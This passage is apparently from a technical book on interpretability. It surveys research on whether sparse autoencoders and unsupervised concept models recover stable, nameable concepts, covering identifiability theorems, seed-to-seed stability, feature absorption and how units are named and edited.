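Deep networks can bend the axes as well as rotate them, and this brings the ambiguity back. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved it for disentangled representations, in which changing one underlying factor, such as size, changes only one learned value. Their theorem assumes that there are at least two factors and that their joint density is a product, p(z) = p(z₁)p(z₂)…p(z_d), which means that the factors are continuous and independent. There are then infinitely many one-to-one functions f for which:

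- f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, and
- every new factor depends on every old one (∂fᵢ/∂uⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j, almost everywhere).

Both sets of factors generate the same photographs with the same probabilities, so a method that uses only the photographs can't distinguish between the two sets. A representation that is disentangled for one set is entangled for the other.

Such a function is easy to build for the square. A photograph at (0.977, 0.5) shows a bird larger than 97.7% of the others, in average light. The function stretches each value onto a bell curve, which gives (2, 0), then rotates the axes as before and squeezes the results back into the range from 0 to 1. The new concepts are evenly spread and independent, like the old ones. Setting the original size concept to its midpoint moves the photograph to (0.5, 0.5), while setting the first new concept to its midpoint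 moves it to about (0.84, 0.16).

The theorem rules out a method that works on every possible dataset. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that even infinite data would not make such a method possible. Real data may have extra structure that a suitable method could exploit, but the method needs either assumptions that fit the data or some supervision. A few labels may be enough to fix the axes. The theorem doesn't apply directly to SAEs, because most values in an SAE's code are exactly zero and the code therefore has no joint density of the kind the theorem assumes.

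Locatello and colleagues also tested how much chance matters in practice. They trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images whose true factors, such as shape and position, were known. The models were variational autoencoders, which compress an image into a few numbers, ten in this study, and reconstruct the image from those numbers. They compared six training objectives at six strengths each, with 50 random seeds for every combination. The seed sets the chance elements of training, such as the starting weights.

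The choice of objective explained only 37% of the variation in how well the models separated the true factors. Objective and strength together explained 59%, and the rest came from the random seed. The researchers also did not find a reliable way to pick out the good runs without labels. When they took settings that had done well on one dataset and measure and tried them on a different dataset and measure, the result matched or beat a randomly chosen model 54.9% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

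### What has to be assumed

*A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a general way to work out which assumptions are enough for the same data to give the same concepts again. It treats concept extraction as explaining where the activations came from. An explanation consists of the distribution of the concepts and the way they produce activations. Together these imply a concept extractor, a rule for inferring the concepts from the activations.

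Two explanations can produce identical activations and still imply different extractors. In the simplest example, a layer has two equally likely states, "high" and "low". Under one explanation, concept A is behind three quarters of the inputs and produces "high" two thirds of the time, while concept B is behind the rest and always produces "low". "High" then occurs ¾ × ⅔ = ½ of the time. Under the other explanation, concepts C and D are equally common, and C always produces "high" while D always produces "low". When the layer is low, the extractor for the first explanation assigns A and B a probability of ½ each, whereas the extractor for the second assigns D a probability of 1.

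Their intersection theorem concerns re-descriptions of the concepts, such as rotations. A re-description can go undetected only if the new concepts have a distribution that the assumptions allow and the new mapping from concepts to activations is also of an allowed kind. If only changes of order and scale meet both conditions, the concepts are identifiable. This result holds when different concept values always produce different activations, apart from noise of a known and well-behaved kind, and when all the allowed distributions cover the same range of concepts.

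If size and brightness are independent, each have a variance of 1, and produce the activations linearly, then applying any invertible linear map to them gives new concepts that also produce the activations linearly. Of these maps, only rotations and reflections keep the variances at 1 and the concepts uncorrelated. Normally distributed concepts stay independent under all rotations and reflections. If at most one concept is normal, only changes of order and sign keep them independent.

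The theorem matters for editing because an edit to a concept passes through the extractor. The extractor converts the model's activations into concepts, a person changes a concept, and the extractor converts the result back into activations. Two extractors can therefore turn the same edit into different changes to the model, even if both explain the data perfectly.

### One dictionary, two codes

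SAEs have a further ambiguity, because agreement on the concept directions doesn't guarantee agreement on which of them are active. The small SAE from the previous chapter on encoders had decoder directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). Add a fourth unit with the direction (0.8, 0.6), and let the SAE use two units at a time. For activations of (1.4, 1.4), there are now two perfect codes:

- (1.4, 1.4, 0, 0), which uses units 1 and 2
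- (0, 0, 1, 1), which uses units 3 and 4, since (0.6, 0.8) + (0.8, 0.6) = (1.4, 1.4)

A penalty on each active unit doesn't favor either code, because both use two. If a person sets unit 1 to zero, the activations become (0, 1.4) under the first code. Under the second, unit 1 is already zero, so nothing changes.

*Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (Nelson, Karaletsos and Locatello, 2026) uses the same construction to prove a more general result. For some dictionaries, given any continuous encoder that uses at most k units per input, there is another equally accurate continuous encoder that activates different units on some inputs. This requires that the inputs use the part of the space where the directions overlap. The result does not show that trained SAEs have such dictionaries.

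Their measurements suggest that the problem also arises in practice. They used different seeds to train TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Each SAE had 4,096 units, with 40 active at a time. After they matched up the units of two SAEs, the decoder directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.81. But for a typical input, only about 23 of the 40 active units were the same. Some of this disagreement must come from directions that didn't match well, so it can't all be due to ambiguous codes.

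### How often the same units come back

Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two SAEs with 32,768 units each on another layer of Pythia-160M. The SAEs saw the same text in the same order and differed only in the random seed for their starting weights. Because the units of an SAE come in no particular order, they paired each unit with one in the other SAE, choosing the pairs that gave the highest average similarity. They counted a unit as shared if matching by encoder weights and matching by decoder direction gave it the same partner, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 both times.

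By this definition, the two SAEs shared 42% of their units. SAEs with about 131,000 units on Llama 3 8B, a larger open model, shared 30%. Training more SAEs only slowly raised the share of units with a counterpart. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35% of the units in any one had no counterpart in the other eight.

A cosine threshold of 0.7 is loose for anyone who wants to make edits. It allows an angle of just over 45 degrees, so "size" and "large and bright" from the rotation example would narrowly count as the same unit. Most shared units were much more alike than that. The similarities fell into a high group and a low group, with relatively few pairs in between.

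Some units that did not recur were still interpretable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its written explanation scored 0.87 out of 1 for predicting when the unit was active. The unit it was paired with in the other SAE had a cosine similarity to it of 0.10 and responded to short strings of characters inside longer words. Someone who trained only the second SAE might never have found the citation unit.

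Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, are more optimistic. They trained TopK SAEs with 16,384 units on Pythia-160M and found an average cosine similarity of about 0.80 between matched units. This conflicts less with the 42% than it seems to, because an average of 0.80 leaves room for many poor matches, and about 17% of the pairs had a similarity below 0.58. Song and colleagues also chose the training settings that gave the most consistent results, trained their SAEs on a different part of the model and used half as many units. Paulo and Belrose had found that SAEs with fewer units agree more.

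Common units are more consistent across runs than rare ones. In the SAEs that Song and colleagues trained, units active at most 2.4 times per million tokens (words or pieces of words) had an average similarity of 0.51 across runs, compared with 0.96 for the 33 most active units. A language model also compared the written explanations of matched units, and rated the most similar pairs 8.3 out of 10 for similarity of meaning and the least similar 1.7. So when a unit's direction fails to recur, its match in the other run usually has a different meaning.

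The studies disagree about which kind of SAE is most stable. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap with ReLU and an L1 penalty than with TopK, whereas Song and colleagues found the opposite, partly because their ReLU SAEs had many rarely active units. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) agree with Paulo and Belrose. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2, each with 16,384 units. About 52% of the units were stable, meaning that a similar unit appeared in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, appearing in 5% or fewer. With ReLU and an L1 penalty, 81% were stable and only 0.3% unstable. But the ReLU SAEs were less faithful to the model, explaining 83% of the variance in its activations compared with 89% for TopK.

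Longer training reduced the unstable share of TopK units, but the share levelled off at about 8%, even with ten billion tokens of training text.

Gerasimov and colleagues also found a likely reason why many units don't recur. The individual directions of the unstable units differed from run to run, but together they spanned much the same region of activation space each time. We would expect this from the rotation example, in which different runs produce the same plane but different axes within it.

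To test the explanation, the researchers made artificial activations from 100 known directions in a 32-dimensional space, with 20 of them in a single plane. The SAEs recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run. Units for the 20 in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. This shows that crowded directions can cause instability, although instability in real models may have other causes.

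Unstable units matter less on average. When the researchers removed groups of units and ran GPT-2 on the altered reconstructions, removing unstable units harmed its predictions much less than removing stable ones, even when they removed four times as many unstable units to make up for those units' lower activity. Many unstable units responded to fragments of words or to punctuation. The small average effect is reassuring for someone who wants to change a common behaviour, but less so for debugging, where the fault may involve something rare.

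Some units also seem to survive bigger changes than a new seed. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of different sizes on two embedding models, which turn a text into a single list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in the SAEs with 4,096 units had a match in every larger SAE, up to 131,072 units. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared between 26% and 59% of their directions, while the overlap for principal component analysis was at most 15% and usually close to zero. A direction that reappears in different text is unlikely to be an accident of the starting weights.

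### What restores uniqueness

Sparsity can determine which axes are learned. Suppose that no photograph differs from the average in both size and brightness. The round cloud becomes a cross, with every point on one of the two original axes. Describing the photograph at (2, 0) then takes one active unit with the original axes and two with the rotated ones. Minimizing a loss that penalizes active units will therefore select the original axes, provided that the training data include both arms of the cross.

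With more units than dimensions, the directions must also meet a condition. If two different codes with at most s active units each produced the same activations, their difference would give a combination of at most 2s directions that adds up to zero. This cannot happen if every set of 2s or fewer directions is linearly independent, meaning that none of them can be built from the others. The four-unit SAE fails this condition because it uses two units at a time, so 2s is four, and four directions in a two-dimensional space are always dependent. Squires and Ravikumar use their intersection theorem to recover the classical result that the dictionary is unique up to order and scale if the directions meet this condition and every combination of s concepts occurs in the data.

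Song and colleagues argue that TopK SAEs can come close to these conditions, since TopK fixes the number of active units. In a small artificial test with 16 true directions, TopK recovered them with an average similarity of 0.97, compared with 0.63 for a standard SAE. But the theorem they rely on requires a specific set of k × C(d, k)² codes, where d is the number of units, k is the number active at once and C(d, k) is the number of ways to choose them. Far less data can be enough in an easy case, since the artificial test used only 50,000 points where the formula gives about 940,000. With 16,384 units and 64 active, as in the GPT-2 experiments, the formula gives a number with more than 360 digits, so the theorem offers no guarantee for a real language model.

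Peng and colleagues extend the uniqueness result to dictionaries of other sizes. Suppose a dictionary of M directions describes the activations exactly, using at most K directions per input, and every combination of K directions occurs in sufficiently varied amounts. Then no other dictionary of M directions can describe the activations exactly with K or fewer directions per input. A smaller dictionary would need at least 2K directions for some inputs.

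All these guarantees require concepts to occur in varied combinations. If two concepts always occur together in fixed proportions, as with the red shoulder patch and the reeds, no method can separate them from activations alone. Concepts in a hierarchy cause a subtler problem. Every sparrow is a bird, so a "sparrow" unit should never be active without a "bird" unit. Peng and colleagues show that in such cases the direction for the narrower concept isn't fixed.

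Suppose the bird direction is (1, 0), the sparrow direction is (0, 1), and a photograph contains 2 parts bird and 1 part sparrow, giving activations of (2, 1). Another dictionary could keep the bird direction and use (−1, 1) for sparrow. The same photograph then contains 3 parts bird and 1 part sparrow, since 3 × (1, 0) + 1 × (−1, 1) is also (2, 1). Each unit is active on the same photographs in both dictionaries, so a person looking at those photographs would give the units the same names. But switching "sparrow" off leaves (2, 0) with the first dictionary and (3, 0) with the second, which is more bird-like than the original (2, 1).

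Nelson and colleagues look for conditions that researchers can measure on a trained SAE. They prove that two SAEs will have nearly the same dictionary and nearly the same codes if four things hold:

1. **Accuracy.** Both SAEs reconstruct the activations with little error.
2. **Near-orthogonality.** The directions active for any two inputs, taken together, are close to being at right angles.
3. **Rich co-occurrence.** Units appear in many different combinations, so that no two are always active together.
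4. **Varied amounts.** Within each combination, the values of the units vary freely.

Near-orthogonality means that (1 − δ)‖z‖² ≤ ‖Dz‖² ≤ (1 + δ)‖z‖², where D is the dictionary, z is any code that uses only those units, and δ is small. The four-unit SAE violates this badly, because the code (1.4, 1.4, −1, −1) is far from zero but produces activations of exactly zero. Checking every possible combination of units is infeasible, so Nelson and colleagues require the condition only for combinations that occur in the data. The guarantee therefore covers only data like the training data. They made the fourth condition stricter after finding, while formalising the proof for a computer to check, that their original version was too weak.

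They built an identifiable SAE (iSAE) along these lines. It starts from AbsTopK, a version of TopK that keeps the values furthest from zero, including negative ones, so one unit can represent both a concept and its opposite. The iSAE adds a penalty that pushes directions towards right angles to each other. Another version, iSAE-ME, has an encoder that refines the code in several steps. The table shows the average similarity of matched directions between runs, followed by the overlap in active units (the number active in both SAEs divided by the number active in either). DINOv2 is an image model, and the artificial data comes from 4,096 random directions.

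| Version | Artificial data | Pythia-160M | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.61; 0.11 | 0.81; 0.40 | 0.84; 0.52 |
| AbsTopK | 0.94; 0.49 | 0.87; 0.63 | 0.86; 0.52 |
| iSAE | 0.93; 0.49 | 0.86; 0.53 | 0.85; 0.59 |
| iSAE-ME | 1.00; 1.00 | 0.80; 0.38 | 0.81; 0.36 |

On artificial data, iSAE-ME solves the problem almost completely. On real activations, it reconstructs best but is no more stable than ordinary TopK. The iSAE improves on TopK, but on Pythia the whole gain comes from allowing negative values, and the near-orthogonality penalty reduces that gain. Nelson and colleagues suspect that the remaining instability comes mainly from training difficulties.

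The iSAE's units were more stable than TopK's, but it reconstructed Pythia's activations slightly less well. It also scored lower (0.35 compared with 0.38) on a test closer to editing, which measures how well switching units off removes a misleading correlation from a classifier. Nelson and colleagues suggest that zero may be a less natural "off" value when units can be negative.

Another option is to train several SAEs and keep what they have in common. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the units from many runs, removed near-duplicates, and initialized a new SAE with the units that recurred most often. After brief further training, it reconstructed activations almost as well as an ordinary TopK SAE and had far fewer unstable units. This method needs computing time for the extra runs.

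### Stable concepts and human concepts

Researchers measure stability by comparing runs of the same method, so anything the runs share, including the loss and the peculiarities of the data, can make them agree. For example, the merged unit for the red shoulder patch and the reeds lowers the loss whatever the seed, so careful training should find it every time. It would pass a stability test even though it doesn't match a concept that a birdwatcher would use.

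Instability also doesn't show that a unit is meaningless, as the Supreme Court citations illustrate. An SAE can be unstable because it has more units than it needs. When Song and colleagues gave SAEs 160 units to represent 80 known directions, each SAE recovered the true directions well, with an average similarity of 0.95. The SAEs agreed with one another less, at 0.77, because they used their spare units differently.

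A convincing explanation of a unit doesn't show that the unit is stable either. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Hardly any of the units were stable, yet automated explanations of them could still score highly. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, recommends that researchers report stability across seeds alongside reconstruction error, and that they present an SAE's units as one of several valid approximate decompositions. Anyone who wants to use one of those units to edit a model still has to find out what it means.

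## How does a person know what a unit means and what value it should have?

Training without labels produces units that have numbers instead of names. In the bird classifier of De Santis and colleagues, someone had to look at pictures before calling unit 47 "wings" and unit 48 "eyes/beak". To correct such a model, a person needs to know both a name for the unit and the value it should have had for a given photograph.

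### Looking at the most active examples

The usual way to name a unit is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and look for what they have in common. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) shows that this can be misleading, because one dataset can suggest a clear and consistent name that doesn't fit another. The paper studies neurons, which are single entries in a model's activations, in BERT, an early language model from Google. In a set of questions from the website Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages they were about historical events, and in novels they were about characters pulling things out of bags and pockets.

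Across four datasets, the neurons had an average of 2.5 distinct patterns each. Random directions looked just as meaningful. Two annotators both found a pattern in 80% of the top-ten lists for neurons, 82% of those for random directions and 14% of lists of random sentences. This is probably because similar sentences have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region of the activation space. The ten sentences furthest along any direction therefore tend to be close together and have something in common.

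SAE units may well be more coherent than BERT's neurons, but ten examples are still a tiny sample when the datasets contained up to about 200,000 sentences each. A unit can be weakly active on thousands of inputs that look nothing like the top ten, and a person making a correction is usually working with an ordinary input.

Another problem is that photographs show many properties at once. *Restyling Unsupervised Concept Based Interpretable Networks with Generative Models* (Parekh, Bouniot and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a unit for yellow heads. The images that activate it most all show birds with yellow heads, but they also show beaks, feathers and branches. A saliency map may show that the unit's value comes from the head, but not whether the colour, shape or texture matters. Sinha and Zhang list this ambiguity among the main weaknesses of unsupervised concept models, since example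 images leave the interpretation to the user.

Parekh and colleagues avoid this problem by training a small network to translate concept values into the input of an image generator. A person can then raise one unit's value and see which part of the picture changes, so the yellow head stands out from everything else in the photograph. But the picture also depends on the generator and the translating network, so some changes may have little to do with what the classifier uses.

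### Matching units to words

*Discover-then-Name*, which extracts concepts from CLIP with an SAE, names them without anyone looking at pictures. CLIP turns images and texts into vectors in the same space, so Rao and colleagues can compare a unit's decoder direction, **d**, with the vector T(v) for each word v in a list of 20,000 common English words:

name of the unit = the word v with the highest cosine similarity between **d** and T(v)

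This method has the advantage of naming the vector that an intervention would add. It works well for many units. The unit named "asleep", for example, is active on sleeping animals of various species in datasets not used for training. In a user study, people found the SAE's units more consistent and better named than CLIP's own neurons. But the names got worse as the similarity to the closest word fell, and some of the units with low similarity had no consistent meaning.

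Each unit is named with the closest word on a list, even when no word on the list is right. Rao and colleagues found two units that were both named "bridges". When they added "arch bridge" and "suspension bridge" to the list, each unit got the name that fitted it. When they removed "bridge" instead, the units were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively. Someone correcting the unit values for a photograph of a bridge in Ohio would have no reason to change a unit named "lisbon".

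Methods that compare a unit with labelled images have the same weakness. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), a neuron that seems to represent shops or shop windows was named "trader name" because the dataset had no label for either. Adding the missing concepts improves the names, but someone first has to notice that they are missing.

### Descriptions written by a language model

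For SAEs trained on language models, the standard method is to give a second language model the texts that most activate a unit. The second model then writes a short description of what the texts share. Neuronpedia, a public directory of SAE units, publishes such descriptions, and many researchers rely on them.

Some of these descriptions are wrong. *SAEExplainer* (2026) gives two examples from Neuronpedia. One unit was described as "web development" but was active on code in the programming language Dart. Another was described as representing third-person singular verbs but was active on the word "Hates" in film titles. When the researchers generated new texts from each description, the texts did not activate the corresponding unit.

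A description can also be right in one language and fail in another. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (Karne, 2026) tested this with Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and the Cyrillic alphabet. Converting a sentence from one to the other changes only the letters. Karne selected units that were active on both an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase, and whose descriptions were about content. These units missed the same meaning up to four times as often in Serbian as in reworded English, and up to 1.35 times as often in Cyrillic as in Latin letters. The first figure is probably too high, because the selection favoured English and Russian, but this doesn't affect the comparison between alphabets. Nothing in the descriptions indicated that they applied less well to Serbian.

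Descriptions of SAE units are difficult to check because the units have no official meaning. Usually another language model scores each description by using it to predict when the unit will be active. *DECODE* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) points out that language models then both write and grade the descriptions, and that different models often contradict each other about the same unit. A low score may mean that the description missed a pattern, such as a shared word ending or topic, or that the unit has no coherent pattern. *DECODE* uses agreement between several models as a substitute for the truth and has people review selected cases, but it acknowledges that the models may agree because they share a bias.

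The scores need checking too. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) proposes a simple test that takes a correct concept and adds its label to random inputs that don't have the concept. The score should fall. If it doesn't, the scoring method can't distinguish the right name from one that is too broad.

*SAEVerbalizer* (2026) trains a language model to describe a unit from its decoder direction, without example texts. This works even for units and SAEs not used in training. But the model was trained on filtered Neuronpedia descriptions, and the evaluation measured agreement with descriptions of the same kind, so the method could reproduce their mistakes.

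Even if a description fits every example, it may not predict when the unit will be active. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, gave a language model 15 texts that activated a unit and asked it for ten more of the same kind. The unit's sensitivity is the share of new texts that activated it. Of 1,347 units with descriptions that scored at least 0.9 out of 1, 82 had a sensitivity of 0.5 or less, and 23 had 0.2 or less. When people compared generated texts that had failed to activate a unit with texts that did activate it, they rated 79% of the failed texts "indistinguishable", almost the same as the 83% for real examples, so poor generated texts do not explain the low sensitivity.

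Most well-described units therefore passed, but Tian and colleagues had to leave out rarely active units, and those units may be worse. They also found that average sensitivity falls as SAEs get wider.

### Splitting and absorption

One reason why a unit misses examples of its concept is that another unit covers them. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, studied this with a concept that anyone can check, the first letter of a word. They used SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B, a small language model, and measured how well a unit matches a letter with the F1 score:

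F1 = 2 × overlap / (inputs that activate the unit + inputs that have the concept)

The overlap is the number of inputs that both activate the unit and contain the concept. The score ranges from 0, when the unit is never active on the concept, to 1, when the match is perfect.

Feature splitting occurs when two or more units each represent part of a concept. One SAE had a unit for words beginning with a lowercase "l" and another for words beginning with a capital "L". Chanin and colleagues consider this fairly harmless, because both units are easy to find and the distinction makes sense. A person who wants to change "starts with L" has to change both. Changing a concept is harder when the split is arbitrary, as when two units each cover a random-seeming selection of mathematical terms. Kim and colleagues call this incoherent splitting, and note that each unit looks fine when examined alone.

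Feature absorption is harder to notice. Unit 6510 in one SAE seems to mean "starts with S", with an F1 of 0.81. It is active on most words that begin with S but not on "short", which has its own unit, 1085. The language model can still spell "short", so the information about its first letter must be somewhere other than unit 6510.

Chanin and colleagues found it in unit 1085. They had trained a probe to detect words that start with S, and unit 1085's decoder direction pointed slightly along the probe's direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.12, about a fifth of unit 6510's. But on "short", unit 1085 was about five times as active as unit 6510 usually is, so it added about as much "starts with S" to the activations as unit 6510 usually does. Setting unit 1085 to zero affected the model's spelling of "short" far more than changing any other unit did. When the researchers first removed the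 part of unit 1085 that pointed along the probe's direction, setting the unit to zero no longer had a significant effect.

The sparsity penalty explains why this happens. Suppose "starts with S" lies along (1, 0) and "short" along (0, 1). The word "sofa" then has activations of (1, 0), and "short", which has both properties, has (1, 1). Two SAEs can reconstruct both words perfectly:

| SAE | Direction of the S unit | Direction of the "short" unit | Code for "sofa" | Code for "short" |
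|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without absorption | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| With absorption | (1, 0) | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |

The SAE with absorption has the lower loss because it uses one active unit for "short" instead of two. Its S unit has the same decoder direction as before, and its most active examples still all start with S, so naming the unit from either would not reveal that it is inactive on "short". In the previous chapter, the bird and sparrow units were both active on every sparrow, and only the sparrow unit's direction was uncertain. With absorption, the broader unit is also inactive on some inputs where its name implies it should be active.

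To confirm the cause, Chanin and colleagues trained small SAEs on artificial activations made from four known directions, one per concept. When the concepts occurred independently, the SAE recovered them perfectly. When one concept occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the broader concept into the narrower one. They also found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested on real language models, more often in wider and sparser ones. The true rate is probably higher than they measured, because they counted only cases where one absorbing unit clearly outweighed all the others.

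First letters are convenient to test because every word has a known right answer. Nobody has a list of right answers for a concept like deception, so a gap in a "deception" unit would be much harder to find.

### From concept to unit and back

A person can connect units with names by starting from a concept and looking for the unit that fits it best, or by starting from a unit and looking for the concept that fits it best. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats a concept as the set of inputs that have it and a unit as the set of inputs that activate it. Both searches compare these same sets, but they can give different results.

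They illustrate this with tigers and cars. Suppose there are ten photographs of tigers and 50 of cars, and an encoder with three units (the numbers are invented):

| Unit | Active on tigers | Active on cars | F1 for "tiger" | F1 for "car" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.18 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 50 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 10 | 40 | 0.33 | 0.80 |

The best unit for "tiger" is unit 3, but the best name for unit 3 is "car", and the best unit for "car" is unit 2. Someone who switched off unit 3 to suppress "tiger" would therefore affect far more cars than tigers.

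Zhang and colleagues found this kind of mismatch in trained SAEs. They first used artificial data with overlapping concepts. For each concept, they chose the best unit or combination of units, then found the best name for that choice. For broad concepts, whose units also covered the whole of some other concept, the name differed from the original concept in 83% of cases with ReLU SAEs and 80% with TopK SAEs. For narrow concepts, it differed in less than 5% of cases.

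They then returned to first letters, using 36 SAEs trained on Gemma 2 2B. For each letter, they took the most selective unit that was active on at least 70% of the words beginning with it. Only 5% of these units closely matched their letter. The unit for "b" was also active on "getBean" and "listBox", so it seems to represent something like "b near the start". A rule describing this unit scored 0.93 on a held-out sample of tokens, but its F1 on the whole vocabulary was only 0.55. Only 0.3% of the concepts they tested in these SAEs led to a unit whose best name was the original concept.

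These results suggest another explanation for absorption. In one SAE, the unit for "s" missed 682 tokens that begin with the letter, so its name is a poor guide to when it is active. Of those tokens, 306 activated a unit for the fragment "st". The "st" unit was also active on "estanding", which doesn't begin with S, so it isn't just a narrower version of "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues describe absorption as damage during training to a concept the SAE should have learned. On Zhang and colleagues' account, the SAE may have learned two overlapping concepts of its own, neither of which is "starts with S". In that case, anyone hoping to repair the unit may find there is no complete "starts with S" unit to restore.

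### How well do LCBM's concepts match human ones?

LCBM has some of the best evidence that an image classifier can learn recognisable concepts without labels. For five datasets that come with concept labels, De Santis and colleagues paired each learned unit with a labelled concept, choosing the pairs that matched best overall, and calculated the average F1:

| Model | Odd or even digits | Sums of two digits | CIFAR-100 | Skin lesions | CUB birds |
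|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LCBM | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.60 | 0.58 | 0.55 |
| SENN | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Label-free CBM | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.58 | 0.45 |
| BotCL (contrastive) | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| ProtoPNet | 0.26 | 0.24 | 0.31 | 0.16 | 0.28 |

ProtoPNet classifies images by comparing their parts with parts of training images. Label-free CBM gets its concept values from CLIP, but LCBM beats it on four datasets and ties with it on the fifth. The paper reports LCBM's largest lead over the next-best model as 0.36, but that is its lead over Label-free CBM. The next-best model on the digits is SENN, which LCBM beats by 0.27.

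The highest scores are for the easiest concepts. In the digit tasks the labelled concepts are the ten digits, and recognising the digit helps a model tell odd from even. In CIFAR-100 the concepts are groups of classes, such as flowers or large carnivores, so the class labels already contain much of the information about them. CUB's concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, are closest to the blackbird example, and there the average F1 is 0.55. If 100 birds have a striped wing and a unit is active on 100 birds, an F1 of 0.55 means that only 55 of them have the striped wing. De Santis and colleagues also used the concept labels to pair units with concepts and to give LCBM as many units as there were labelled concepts, which someone without labels could not do.

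They also asked 72 people to judge the concepts, with BotCL as the comparison. Each person answered 18 questions of three kinds:

- **Intruder:** find the one image out of five that doesn't belong to the concept.
- **Completion:** look at four images of a concept and choose another that fits.
- **Naming:** describe a set of images in one or two words, or write "no pattern".

People did better with LCBM's concepts, by up to 25% at finding intruders and up to 64% at completing sets. The names they gave these concepts were also more alike, as measured by a language model that compares short texts.

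This is good evidence that LCBM's concepts look coherent, but weaker evidence that people know what the concepts mean, because the pictures came from the seven training images that activated each unit most. In the paper's sample question, the intruder is the only bird in the set, but it is also the only animal with a black coat. People can therefore find it without agreeing on what the concept is, and "not a bird" and "not black" would lead to different corrections. The naming task comes closer to testing what someone needs to know to make a correction, but it measured whether people agreed with one another, not whether their names predicted when the unit would be active on other photographs.

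### What value should the unit have?

The birdwatcher could correct the red shoulder patch from 0.1 to 1 because 1 meant "present" in the labels. Without labels, the encoder's output is the only definition of a unit's value, so there is no separate standard to check it against. A person can say only that the value disagrees with the unit's name, which may mean that either the encoder or the name is wrong.

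De Santis and colleagues give an example from CIFAR-100 in which LCBM correctly classified an image of a turtle, but one of the active units was one they interpret as "trucks". They consider this a mistake by the encoder. If they are right, the unit's correct value is 0. But the unit might represent something that trucks and this turtle have in common, such as a bulky shape close to the ground, and then the correct value would be 1. A person can't tell which value is correct from the seven images that activate the unit most.

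Absorption can make a sensible correction harmful. In the example above, the S unit has a value of 0 for the word "short". That is correct for this SAE, even though the word starts with S, because the "short" unit already supplies the "starts with S" direction. Someone who knows the S unit as "starts with S" would naturally set it to 1. The activations would then change from (1, 1) to (2, 1), giving the word twice as much "starts with S" as it should have.

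To set many units, a person must also choose an amount, not just yes or no. An SAE unit might have a value of 2.06 on one word and 0.4 on another, and a person can't tell from a name like "formal tone" which value a given paragraph should have. This problem can arise even when concepts have labels. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) asks how a person can intervene without knowing which internal value corresponds to a concept label. CBMs usually avoid the question by making every concept yes-or-no, so "beak shape" with five options becomes five concepts.

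In LCBM, De Santis and colleagues similarly switch a unit on by setting its value to 1 and replacing its embedding with the unit's prototype. This method doesn't determine whether the concept should be on. It also discards any detail in the original embedding, since the prototype is the same for every photograph.

*Chat-CBM* (2025) calls direct user interventions on existing unsupervised CBMs "nearly infeasible". Its own model passes the concepts to a language model as text, so a user can discuss them. To test this at scale, the researchers had a second language model play the user and choose which concepts to emphasise, remove or add. Within five interventions, accuracy rose above that of the competing models. But the simulated user knew the correct class of every image, which a real user would not, so it could work backwards from the class to the concepts.

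### Why random swaps are not corrections

De Santis and colleagues had no true values for most of their units, so they couldn't measure the benefit of corrections as Koh and colleagues did. Instead, they switched units at random, turning active ones off and inactive ones on with a given probability. They call these switches negative interventions.

As the probability rose, accuracy fell sharply on five of the seven datasets. On CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, LCBM's drops were among the largest of any model tested. The researchers describe the response as minimal on skin lesions and on odd and even digits. But they also report that accuracy on the digits dropped to 50%, the same as guessing between two classes, so the units seem to matter there too.

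They see a large fall as a good sign, and in one respect it is, because the swaps show that LCBM's classifier uses the on–off values. Supervised models that use embeddings often barely respond to interventions without special training, because the classifier can get what it needs from the embeddings. LCBM's classifier could have ignored the on–off values in the same way.

But swapping a unit's value can cause damage even if the unit has no clear meaning. Turning off the merged unit for the red shoulder patch and the reeds would make a model miss red-winged blackbirds, just as turning off a pure "red patch" unit would. Damage is also much easier to cause than to repair. Thirty on–off units have about a billion combinations, and very few of them describe any real photograph. Random swaps will usually produce one that doesn't, while a correction has to produce one that fits the particular picture.

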